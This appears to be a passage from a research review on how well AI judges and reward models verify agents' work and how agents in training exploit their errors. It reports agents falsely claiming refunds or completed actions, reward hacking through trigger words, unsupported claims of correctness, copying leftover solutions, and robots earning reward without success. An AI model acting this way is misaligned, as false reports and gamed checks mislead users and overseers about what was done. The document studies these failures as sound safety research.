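Judges also have trouble with false claims that researchers didn't plant. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks, with a program checking the final database to determine whether each attempt succeeded. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent's final message claimed a result that didn't exist, such as a refund. These false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

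Advani then gave five prompted judges a mixture of these false claims, honest failures and real successes. Given a random real success and a random false claim, even the best combination of judge and prompt would rate the real success as more likely to be complete only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the closing message, supplying a checklist, or revealing the full task specification didn't help. Judges gave transcripts with phrases that assert success completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the actual outcome. The test is hard because Advani picked the false claims by their confident endings. Even so, a simple classifier of word patterns, trained on the program's results, ranked such pairs correctly 83% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, so the transcripts contained clues that the judges missed.

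A false claim of completion is easy to learn during training, and it appears in the part of the record that affects verdicts most. Agents may not even have to discover the behavior during training. In Advani's data, false claims made up 6% of all attempts by agents that were not being trained against these judges, compared with the 1% starting rate in the earlier calculation.

### Two benchmarks from 2025

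*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found similar weaknesses on web tasks. It collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, covering 351 tasks from five existing web benchmarks. Six experts labeled the trajectories and could open the environment when the screenshots were insufficient. None of the twelve prompted judges reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o reading a text description of the final page, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall on successful trajectories.

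Two of their examples match failures defined earlier in this report. In the first, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed each time, and then wrote that it had applied it. The judge accepted the run and repeated the claim in its explanation. In the second, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart, stopped, and told the user which cereal it had found. This was early stopping with a truthful report, but the judge falsely stated in its explanation that the agent had bought the cereal.

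Lù and colleagues also tested a condition missing from the screenshot tests above, in which a GPT-4o mini judge received the agent's reasoning and actions without any view of the final page. Precision was 60.7%, compared with 64.5% when the judge also had the final screenshot. This is one small judge, but the result fits the finding that verdicts depend mainly on text.

*CUARewardBench* (2025) covers desktop software. Seven agents produced its 272 trajectories on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an Ubuntu computer, and people labeled them. The dataset excludes tasks that nearly all or none of the agents solved, as well as runs of 25 steps or more. Among seven open models tested as judges, GLM-4.5V had the highest precision, 82.9%, with an accuracy of 80.1%.

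A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, so the gap between 69.8% and 82.9% doesn't show that judges do better on desktop tasks. Just over half the trajectories in *CUARewardBench* are successes. In *AgentRewardBench*, the expert-judged success rates for individual agents on three of the benchmarks average about 27%. If that rate held throughout, the best web judge accepted about 13% of failures. GLM-4.5V accepted 16.5%, and its precision would be about 63% at a success rate of 27%. *VeriCUA* measured the same effect. A plain vision-language judge accepted 27.9% of failures on OSWorld and 24.8% on tasks in scientific software, but its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and 42.9% on the scientific tasks, where the agent succeeded less often.

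Changing only the prompt can make a judge much more lenient or strict. The result above came from a prompt that told GLM-4.5V to look for redundant steps and the first error. When the prompt instead told it to describe the screens and then decide, its success recall rose from 77.0% to 92.8%, but the share of failures it accepted also rose, from 16.5% to 29.3%.

Training a judge doesn't necessarily make it better outside its training tasks. *CUARewardBench* tests the judge from *SEAgent*, which was trained on 860 trajectories from 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. Across the benchmark's ten categories of software, the judge accepted 20.1% of successes and 9% of failures. Its accuracy was 54.8%, slightly below that of the model it started from.

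Only one of 53 analyzed mistakes by the judge GLM-4.5V came from missing evidence, which suggests that this is a minor problem on these tasks. In that case, the agent had compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size. In most of the others, the judge misread a screen or an action, reasoned badly from correct observations, or lacked knowledge of the software. For instance, it accepted a run in which the agent had struck through all but the last few characters of a line of text.

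### Task checkers reject valid work

Human labels can also be used to test the task checkers themselves. In *AgentRewardBench*, the rule-based checkers that came with the tasks had a precision of 83.8%, well above any judge's, but they recognized only 55.9% of successes. When a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, an agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the checker rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. On one of the benchmarks, experts judged that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 55.1% of tasks, compared with 30.8% according to the checkers and 64.1% according to a GPT-4o judge.

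*Agentic Reward Modeling* describes a similar audit of the scripts in a corrected version of OSWorld. Its annotators found no failures among the runs the scripts had accepted. Among the rejected runs, one annotator found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35. In one of these, the agent had switched Chrome to Korean with typed commands instead of the menus. In another, it had put a new column in position D, but the script checked only column C.

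Checkers that models write have the same weakness. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, then tested the checkers on hidden valid and invalid solutions. The checkers were consistently better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Most of the wrong rejections the researchers analyzed came from checkers that rejected every solution they were tested on.

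Such wrong rejections do less harm in training, but they distort tests that use a checker to define true success, because an accurate judge looks lenient whenever the checker rejects a valid run. Sun, Cheng and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's scripts, and 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judges accepted and the scripts rejected. The scripts were probably wrong about some of these. The judges' apparent false-positive rate also rose from 20% to 37% on runs longer than 16 steps, possibly because the last five screenshots reveal little about a long task.

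### Judges that accept few failures

Judges are often too lenient, but not always. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five underlying models on 931 human-labeled trajectories from Android phones. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The paper also examined cases that at least four of five methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the underlying model, 71 of the 78 cases were wrong acceptances, often of runs that ignored a condition or completed only part of the task. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 were wrong rejections, frequently because the judge focused on the final screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier.

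Wang and colleagues' results on which inputs help a judge partly contradict those from *OSReward*. Going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, while adding the agent's reasoning helped one model by about 1.6 points and made almost no difference to another. Differences in design could explain this, because Wang and colleagues spread their screenshots across the whole run and left out the reasoning by default, so the images added more new information.

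Some judges accept hardly any failures. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that call software functions, one judge passed only 2 of 56 runs that people had marked as failures, but it also rejected 12 of 44 successes. Another judge accepted 17.9% of failures on the same runs. For *iOSWorld* (2026), people and a judge assessed the individual requirements of iPhone tasks. When they disagreed, the judge was too lenient in 79 cases and too strict in 69. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports the strongest result. Annotators who couldn't see the judge's scores reviewed 480 runs that it had accepted across 16 applications, and marked 475 as full successes, five as partial successes, and none as failures. Each of these studies covers a single benchmark's tasks, so the results may not hold on an arbitrary website.

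Researchers disagree about how to get such results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false-positive rates of at least 45% and 22% for two earlier judging methods, and a rate near zero for a redesigned one. Giving the earlier methods the same underlying model brought only modest improvement, so the paper credits the design. Wang and colleagues found that a simple prompt did as well as the elaborate methods, and that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method once they set aside the two weakest methods. How a judge receives the visual evidence may also matter. In *EVIDENT* (2026), agreement with people was 58–72% when the judge received raw screenshots and 89–97% when an earlier step had extracted the relevant evidence. Those judgments covered both the outcome and whether the evidence supported the agent's result.

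### What changes when the agent trains against the judge

None of the trajectories in *OSReward*, *AgentRewardBench* or *CUARewardBench* came from an agent that was optimizing against the judge under test. In the notebook example, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 21% to 84% during training, so a static test at the start would have found only the 21% rate.

A benchmark can also miss a serious weakness because it contains no example of it. Suppose one failed attempt in a thousand includes a phrase that always makes the judge mark the attempt as successful. A collection of 579 failures, the number in *OSReward*, would have a 56% chance of containing no such attempt, and a single such attempt would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the false-positive rate. A training run with 51,200 attempts would produce dozens of them if most attempts failed, and GRPO could reinforce the phrase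 each time.

The hard cases in *OSReward* may be a better guide to the later stages of training than the full set, because many are failures that look like successes. But they are hard in ways that confused human annotators. An agent in training would search for whatever confuses its particular judge, which could be something no person would find convincing.

The benchmark's mix of failures also differs from that in live training. Sun, Cheng and colleagues removed runs that were persistently blocked, while access and environment problems caused about half of the failures that Yang and colleagues inspected. A judge's failure recall on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether it would catch an agent that meets a login wall and reports success anyway. Annotators who see only the recorded trajectory also miss some of the same failures as the judge, such as a payment that fails after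 the last screenshot.

Static results can still help in choosing a judge. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO four times, changing only the source of the reward, and measured true success with the environment's own checker. In this table, accuracy is agreement with human labels on finished trajectories from the same environment. The last column gives the agent's best result on the easier tasks it trained on.

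| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Agent's true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate judges produced better agents, and of the two judges with equal accuracy, the one with higher precision produced the better agent. The evidence for that second result is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The study also covers only three judges in one environment, and the agent trained on the checker had an advantage because the checker was also used to test it. The agents trained on judges finished 9 to 15 points behind that agent. Random errors that slowed learning could explain this gap, as could false successes that the agents had learned to produce. Distinguishing these explanations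 requires tracking both the judge's reward and true success throughout training.

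## Training runs where the reward rises and real success does not

Researchers can most easily compare the reward with true success on tasks that have a checker. They corrupt the checker's verdicts, train a model on the corrupted verdicts, and measure success with the original ones. These experiments use mathematics and programming tasks, in which the model writes an answer rather than operating a website. They show how a flawed reward affects learning, but not how often this happens with web agents.

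### Errors injected into a correct checker

Random errors in the reward can do little damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. On the reversed questions, training favored every wrong answer over every right one, but the other 60% of questions outweighed that effect. With half the questions reversed, the model learned nothing, as theory predicts when *J* is zero.

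Other runs were less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate. Gupta and Joshi also report results from *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), where reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a lone false success in a group receives a large advantage, whereas a group of failures all marked as successes has no effect on training.

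Egashira and colleagues changed the kind of error by training models on arithmetic tasks with a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing a certain trigger. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with the correct checker solved 85.6% of problems on the first try. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python" and leveled off at 64.3% when the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly". The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

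The drop in accuracy tracked how often the model used the trigger before training, multiplied by the average advantage it received when it did.

Models also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed on mathematics problems. The models mostly ended up submitting empty answers, usually within about 170 steps. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026) trained a model against a fine-tuned judge, and the reward diverged from an independent checker's verdicts only near step 450, so a run stopped at step 400 would not have shown the problem.

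A gap between reward and true success can also be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used programming tests that wrongly accept some faulty programs. The leaks raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points. The reward was inflated throughout, but the false successes didn't become more common over 800 steps, so the model hadn't learned to produce them. A single comparison of reward and success can't show whether a model is learning to produce such errors, so researchers have to check whether the gap grows.

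### Three judges for the same web agent

Yang and colleagues trained the same web agent against three different judges, although this comparison is a small part of their paper. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, therefore go slightly too far in concluding that nobody has yet studied the verification of agents' work in training.

The agent is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It first imitated 412 successful trajectories from a much larger model, then practiced on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. Each round of training used 48 tasks with five attempts at each, for a total of 240 attempts, and the main run lasted 90 rounds. Training used no KL penalty.

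One training run took its reward from GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge. Another used the paper's distilled judge, a smaller model trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts. In both runs, the training reward and the evaluation success rate rose steadily and followed similar curves. A third run used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, a general-purpose model not trained on those verdicts. Its training reward was higher than in the other two runs, but its evaluation success rate was substantially lower. The paper plots the result but doesn't state the size of the gap.

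Yang and colleagues call this "clear reward hacking behavior". It is the closest published evidence of overoptimization in a web agent, but a lenient judge could also explain it. Such a judge gives higher rewards even if the agent never learns to exploit it. If the judge had the acceptance rates that *OSReward* reports for Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger model from the same family, an agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts would earn an average reward of 0.68. With an accurate judge, an agent that succeeds on 50% would earn only 0.50. The lenient judge would also slow learning, so an agent trained with it could end with a higher reward and a lower success rate than one trained with an accurate judge.

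The shape of the curves would help distinguish these explanations, because random errors alone should not make success stall or fall. Labeling samples of accepted attempts from the start and end of training would give stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues don't report such labeling for this run or describe what the agent learned to do.

The evaluation curves have a weakness because they are also based on GPT-4.1's judgments. For the run with the untuned judge, they provide a check by a different model. But in the run trained on GPT-4.1's judgments, the same model supplied both the reward and the measure of success, so an agent that learned to fool it would also have scored higher in evaluation. The run with the distilled judge has a similar problem.

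The final benchmark scores are a somewhat better test because they come from GPT-4o and o4-mini:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on GPT-4.1 | Trained on the distilled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (595 tasks) | 60.2% | 74.1% | 68.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) | 47.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| DeepShop (150 tasks) | 48.7% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| Average | 52.0% | 68.4% | 68.3% |

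The gains are large, and the two judges produced almost identical averages. The difference on DeepShop is seven tasks, which could easily be chance. But GPT-4o and o4-mini come from the same company as GPT-4.1, so these scores don't rule out exploitation of errors that all three models share.

The distilled judge has been compared with human labels, but only on trajectories from other agents. On *AgentRewardBench*, its precision was 72.8% and its success recall 72.5%. Yang and colleagues regard these scores as a lower bound on its quality, because the benchmark's trajectories lack most of the browser notes the judge normally receives and include unfamiliar actions. On 500 of their own trajectories, the judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time.

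Training reward and evaluation success also diverged in two of their other experiments. In one, the agent updated three times on each batch of attempts instead of twice. The reward stayed high, but evaluation success peaked early and then declined. In the other, the agent only imitated attempts the judge accepted. Its training rewards were competitive at first, but its evaluation success fell below 30%, while the success rate of the agent trained with GRPO rose above 50%.

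GPT-4.1 was the default judge in training and also judged the evaluation, so a general trick for fooling it should have raised both scores. The declines more likely had another cause, such as relying too heavily on old attempts, which is how Yang and colleagues explain the first decline. The run with the untuned judge is therefore harder to interpret, because the agent can get worse in evaluation for reasons unrelated to the judge's errors.

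### A simulated robot that collects reward without succeeding

Unlike live websites, a simulator can provide an independent check of whether an agent succeeded. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using only a vision-language model's assessments as the reward. The model classified each attempt as a success or failure from a video and the task description. The simulator determined the true outcome, which was not used in training.

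Averaged over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. Every reward for success was therefore a mistake, and the judge's precision on the agent's attempts was zero. The judge tended to accept attempts too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object.

This case is more convincing than the web agent's because the measure of success doesn't depend on another model. It also shows what can happen when there are no real successes and the judge's mistakes are the only source of positive reward. Improvement isn't guaranteed under those conditions, even in the theory of random errors.

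Gumbsch and colleagues then tested whether changing the judge would help. They used a few expert demonstrations, cut into clips that ended at different points, so that most clips showed unfinished work. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's task description and kept a new version only if it improved the verdicts on the clips. The score they maximized was

$$\text{failure recall} + 0.01 \times \text{success recall}$$

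This puts almost all the weight on rejecting failures. On a task in which the robot had to pick up a can and put it in the right place, the verdicts on the clips changed as follows:

| Task description | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% | 0.74 |
| Rewritten | 68.8% | 0% | 0.69 |

The rewritten description made the judge miss almost a third of successes, and *J* fell slightly. If the judge's errors were purely random, the robot should have learned no better than before, but its true success was clearly higher. The original judge's mistakes must have done more harm than their overall rate suggests, as one would expect if the robot could trigger them repeatedly.

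The comparison isn't exact. Gumbsch and colleagues measured acceptance rates on the same clips they had used to improve the description, and those clips came from experts, whose unfinished work may look different from a learning robot's failures. Their robots also learned by a method other than GRPO. But only the judge's instructions changed, and the benefit appeared on several simulated tasks and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the real robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instructions, though this result comes from only three training runs.

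The untuned judge for the web agent and the judge for the robot were both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, and neither had been adapted. In both studies, a higher reward went with poor performance on the task. The inputs and tasks were too different, though, to conclude that this model is unusually easy to exploit.

### Lenient grading of broken tool calls

A judge can also cause trouble by overlooking bad behavior in successful attempts. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on several kinds of work at once, including office tasks with email, calendars and documents. The agent had to write tool requests in a fixed format, and a parser rejected any that broke it. The reward for office tasks combined automatic checks, the state of the environment and verdicts from a language model.

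At step 93 of training, one attempt earned the maximum reward even though the parser had rejected 90 requests over its 144 turns. The training method gave every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so when such an attempt outscored the others in its group, training made the broken requests more likely along with the useful actions. By step 95, all 256 office attempts used in the update contained rejected requests, which affected 94.3% of the turns. The reward then collapsed because the agent could do little office work without valid tool requests.

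Zhang and colleagues blame the grading, which had penalized invalid requests too little. They restarted from earlier checkpoints and tightened the rules each time:

| Restarted from | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each formatting error, with a minimum reward of zero | Performance declined again by step 146 |
| Step 130 | Also cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 and halved the amount of text allowed | Collapsed at step 187 |
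| Step 170 | Also end the attempt with zero reward at the first broken request | Stable through step 270 |

The revised grading also counted only successful tool calls toward completion, so an agent no longer earned credit for claiming an action without producing any visible effect.

The reward eventually collapsed too, so this isn't a straightforward case of overoptimization. The judge's leniency seems to have let a harmful habit spread until the agent could no longer earn any reward. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because each restart changed several things at once, and no parallel run isolated their effects.

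A similar collapse happened later, apparently for a different reason. By then, the rules penalized broken requests and ended the attempt. Zhang and colleagues tried training on one type of task at a time instead of mixing them in each update, and by step 25 the office reward had fallen to zero, again with tool failures. They suspect that updates on the other tasks had changed the agent too much between office updates. Lenient grading may therefore have contributed to the first collapses without being their only cause.

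The same project also shows that task checkers can be exploited. On programming tasks graded by tests, the agent found copies of the correct solution left in the environment. The tests could confirm that the code worked, but they could not show whether the agent had written it. In one early run, the agent used the copies in 12.3% of all attempts on one set of tasks, and those attempts made up 42.8% of the ones that received a positive reward. Zhang and colleagues then removed the copies and protected the test files.

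### Predicting which error a model will exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on how models find a judge's weaknesses. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a language-model judge as the only source of reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the model, measured true success. People who reviewed 200 responses without knowing the checker's verdicts agreed with it on 195.

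Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, such as an unsupported assertion that the answer is correct. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. The product gives what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{model produces the pattern}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

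Here *N* is the number of attempts per training step, so exposure is the expected number of false successes of that kind per step at the start of training.

Only 19 of the unmodified model's 174,760 responses contained one of these answers, and the model showed no exploitation within 300 steps of training. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned copies of it on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares among the patterns from copy to copy, so that a pattern could be common in one copy and rare in another while the judge's acceptance of it stayed the same.

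Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 runs with seven judges. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in six of these runs, and the model's starting habits alone predicted it in two. For six further runs with only two patterns in the data, Lyu and colleagues recorded in advance which pattern they expected the model to exploit first and roughly when it would take hold. Both predictions were correct in every run.

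Exposure had a smaller advantage in predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Given a random exploited pattern and a random unexploited one, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the judge's acceptance rate alone. So measuring what a judge accepts is useful even without sampling the model. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. One judge told right answers from wrong ones with 97.9% accuracy and was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three.

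Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. The group-relative update explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted attempt receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. This made the advantage of an accepted response 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

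To spread, a pattern also has to be accepted by the judge more often than the model's average response. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won before and predicted which other pattern would replace it. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% average. That pattern never spread, and a different one took over. Blocking a winning pattern delayed the first exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, so fixing a judge's weaknesses one by one may not gain much time.

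The same calculation applies to the invented notebook agent. Suppose it trains with 240 attempts per round, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. If it makes a false claim in 1% of attempts and the judge accepts 90% of those claims, it starts with about 2.2 rewarded false claims per round. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. If the agent instead started with false claims in 6% of attempts, the rate in Advani's customer-service data, there would be about 13 rewarded false claims per round.

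These numbers suggest that false claims may be common enough at the start of training for it to reinforce them. Whether that happens would also depend on how quickly the agent learned to do the tasks properly. The numbers don't predict what a real web agent would do, because the 1.92 threshold comes from one small model trained on mathematics for 300 steps.

The study is also limited because Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model the bad behaviors before training could amplify them, and they looked only for 14 known patterns. A more capable agent might invent a way to fool the judge that an audit planned in advance would not check for.

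### Models already in use

Tests of finished models can show that the models exploit weak grading, but they rarely show why. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with tools and automatic graders. Gupta and Joshi report that the models exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Strengthening the graders reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success, which suggests that the models could often do the work properly.

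Such results can't be traced to a learned reward in training. The graders in the test were programs, and a model may have learned to exploit such graders from training rewards that also came from programs. The agent trained by Zhang and colleagues learned to copy solutions this way.

Models may also learn to cheat by imitation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) in which models first learned from another model's written solutions. Only 1.2% of those solutions contained cheating, yet two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success collapsed. Testing only the finished models would not reveal that the cheating began with the examples.

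To attribute such behavior to a learned reward, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, changing only the source of the reward, and test both for the behavior. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models because the training data and rewards are mostly secret.

### Which failures the training runs demonstrate

The cases differ in what the agent learned and in how well the researchers could measure true success:

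| Training run | Evidence of true success | Behavior that training favored | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, arithmetic | Original checker | Using a trigger word | None of the four |
| Lyu and colleagues, mathematics | Hidden rule-based checker | Worthless answers, including unsupported claims of correctness | False claim of completion |
| Yang and colleagues, websites | GPT-4.1's verdicts | Not described | Unknown |
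| Gumbsch and colleagues, simulated robot | Simulator | Attempts that resemble success on video | Plausible trajectory without the goal |
| Zhang and colleagues, office tasks | Reward and parser records, with no separate measure during the collapse | Broken tool requests | None of the four |

The evidence for false claims of completion is direct, but it comes from mathematics. In four of the six runs with two patterns, the winning pattern was an unsupported claim that the answer was correct. Training made these claims more common even though the hidden checker marked the answers as wrong. The office tasks provide only weak, indirect evidence that agents may learn the same behavior with tools. Zhang and colleagues changed their grading to deny credit for claimed actions that had no effect, but they don't report how often the agent had made such claims.

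The robot kept earning rewards for attempts that the simulator marked as failures. It gave no closing message that could have persuaded the judge, so this is direct evidence that a plausible trajectory can earn rewards without reaching the goal.

None of these runs shows that a learned reward taught an agent to stop early. The models in *AdvJudge-Zero* did something similar when they submitted empty answers and still received the reward, but a mathematics model that submits nothing is weak evidence about an agent that fills a basket and leaves before checkout. The runs also provide no evidence on drift toward the style of demonstrations, because none of them used a reward model trained to recognize an expert's behavior.

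For web agents, the closest evidence is the run with the untuned judge, but it doesn't identify any of the four failures. None of these studies counted false successes, such as false claims or early stops, at several points in a web agent's training and showed that they increased while the judge kept accepting them.

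## Stopping early: evidence from reward design and episode length

No training run described so far shows a learned reward teaching an agent to stop early, but there are two reasons to expect it. A reward that scores every step can give short episodes a higher total reward regardless of what they achieve, and a reward model trained on past trajectories may learn to associate short runs with success. The evidence for the first effect comes mainly from simulated robots, while the second is an inference from the typical length of failed runs.

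### When every step costs something

Suppose a learned reward gives each step a score of −0.1. An agent that works for ten steps collects −1.0, and an agent that quits after three collects −0.3. Quitting scores higher even if the tenth step would have completed the task. If each step scores +0.1 instead, the totals are 1.0 and 0.3, and the agent does best by prolonging the episode as long as possible.

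Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both problems in adversarial imitation, where the reward comes from a discriminator. If *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from an expert, the common formulas have these effects:

| Reward for a step | Sign | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| log *D* | Always negative | End early |
| −log(1 − *D*) | Always positive | Delay the end |
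| log *D* − log(1 − *D*) | Either | End early at the start of training, when the agent is easy to tell from an expert |

The bias arises because an agent receives zero reward after an episode ends, which is higher than the negative reward for each further step. Good imitation doesn't remove it. If an agent copies the experts so well that *D* is 0.5 at every step, log *D* is about −0.69, and ten steps total −6.9. If it instead quits after two such steps, and the discriminator assigns the quitting step only a 5% chance of being an expert's, the total is −4.4, which is still higher than the total for finishing. Finishing would score higher only if that 5% estimate fell below 0.4%.

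The positive formula has the opposite flaw, because it can reward an agent for taking longer. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert goes from a start to a midpoint, then to a goal. Another agent reaches the midpoint, returns to the start, and then makes the whole trip. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a discriminator trained to tell the two apart, the direct trip earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, although the step back earns nothing. A better discriminator wouldn't solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal one that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. An agent that could repeat one expert action every other step forever would earn about 50 times that reward, compared with 9.6 times for an expert who finishes in ten steps.

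In experiments, the sign of the reward alone strongly affected how well agents performed. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, which gave a simulated hopping robot the same positive reward at every step. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because its task rewarded staying upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. They also report that with the third formula, agents commonly end episodes early at the start of training to avoid further negative scores.

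Their remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a separate state and learn a reward for it. If the agent ends too soon, that state makes up a larger share of its record than of the experts' records, and the discriminator can score it as less expert-like. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that this turns a finite task into an endless one and requires changes to the environment. The added state records only that the episode is over, so it corrects the incentive about length but can't show whether the agent bought the notebooks.

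Most web agents trained with a judge receive one verdict for the whole trajectory, so this bias doesn't affect them directly. A rejected attempt earns the same reward after three steps as after fifteen. The bias would return if developers added a penalty for each step. Suppose a completed order earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.1. After three steps, an agent that needs seven more would lose another 0.7 by finishing, so continuing raises its expected reward only if its chance of success is above 70%. The agent would give up first on long, difficult tasks. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but this wouldn't cancel the penalty because attempts in a group differ in length.

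### A bonus that made stopping too cheap

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clearest example of training that caused early stopping, though its model repairs images instead of operating a browser. In each round, the model can edit its image again or declare it done. The paper compares two rewards, using the same starting model, prompts, and random seed for both.

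In one run, the model received a penalty of 0.5 for declaring an incorrect image done, and declaring a correct one done earned nothing beyond the reward for the image itself. The other run added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already correct. These changes lowered the confidence at which stopping broke even from 100% to 50%. After 500 updates, the model trained with the bonus had 116 final failures, and in 112 of them it had declared an incorrect image done. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% in the other run.

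A three-point difference from one seed is weak evidence about accuracy, but the failures are consistent with the incentive. They also didn't depend on fooling the verifier, since the bonus applied only to images the verifier marked as correct. The model could gain by guessing that it had finished, even when another edit might have repaired the image.

### Length as a misleading cue

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that failed runs were much longer than successful ones. A lost agent often keeps trying until it runs out of steps. A reward model trained on such data could therefore learn that short runs tend to succeed.

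Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of successes and 30% of failures take fewer than ten steps. If 43% of all runs succeed, as in *OSReward*, then 64% of the short runs would be successes. A reward model could improve its accuracy by using length, and its training data would contain relatively few short failures to correct it. An agent could then produce many such failures by stopping early.

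This is an inference, because *OSReward* compares run lengths but doesn't test what a reward model learns from them. A direct test would cut the last steps from some successful runs, leaving the task incomplete, and add harmless steps to others. A sound reward model should reject the shortened runs and still accept the padded ones. Prompted judges may have the opposite problem, because in the OSWorld comparison they wrongly accepted long failures more often than short ones, but a classifier trained on the lengths themselves could still reward stopping early.

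### Fewer steps in a trained web agent

As Yang and colleagues trained their agent, the average episode shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9 after 80 rounds, while the success rate rose. The agent wrote more at each step, but the average trajectory still shrank from 10,900 tokens to 7,900. The agent also diagnosed obstacles in 23.7% of steps, up from 14.2%.

The agent's shorter episodes look like efficiency rather than early quitting. The agent can call several tools in one step, so it can click a search box, type a query and press Enter without waiting for a new screenshot after each action. Its largest gain on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, 22.3 percentage points, came on the hard tasks, where an agent that had only learned to quit should have done badly.

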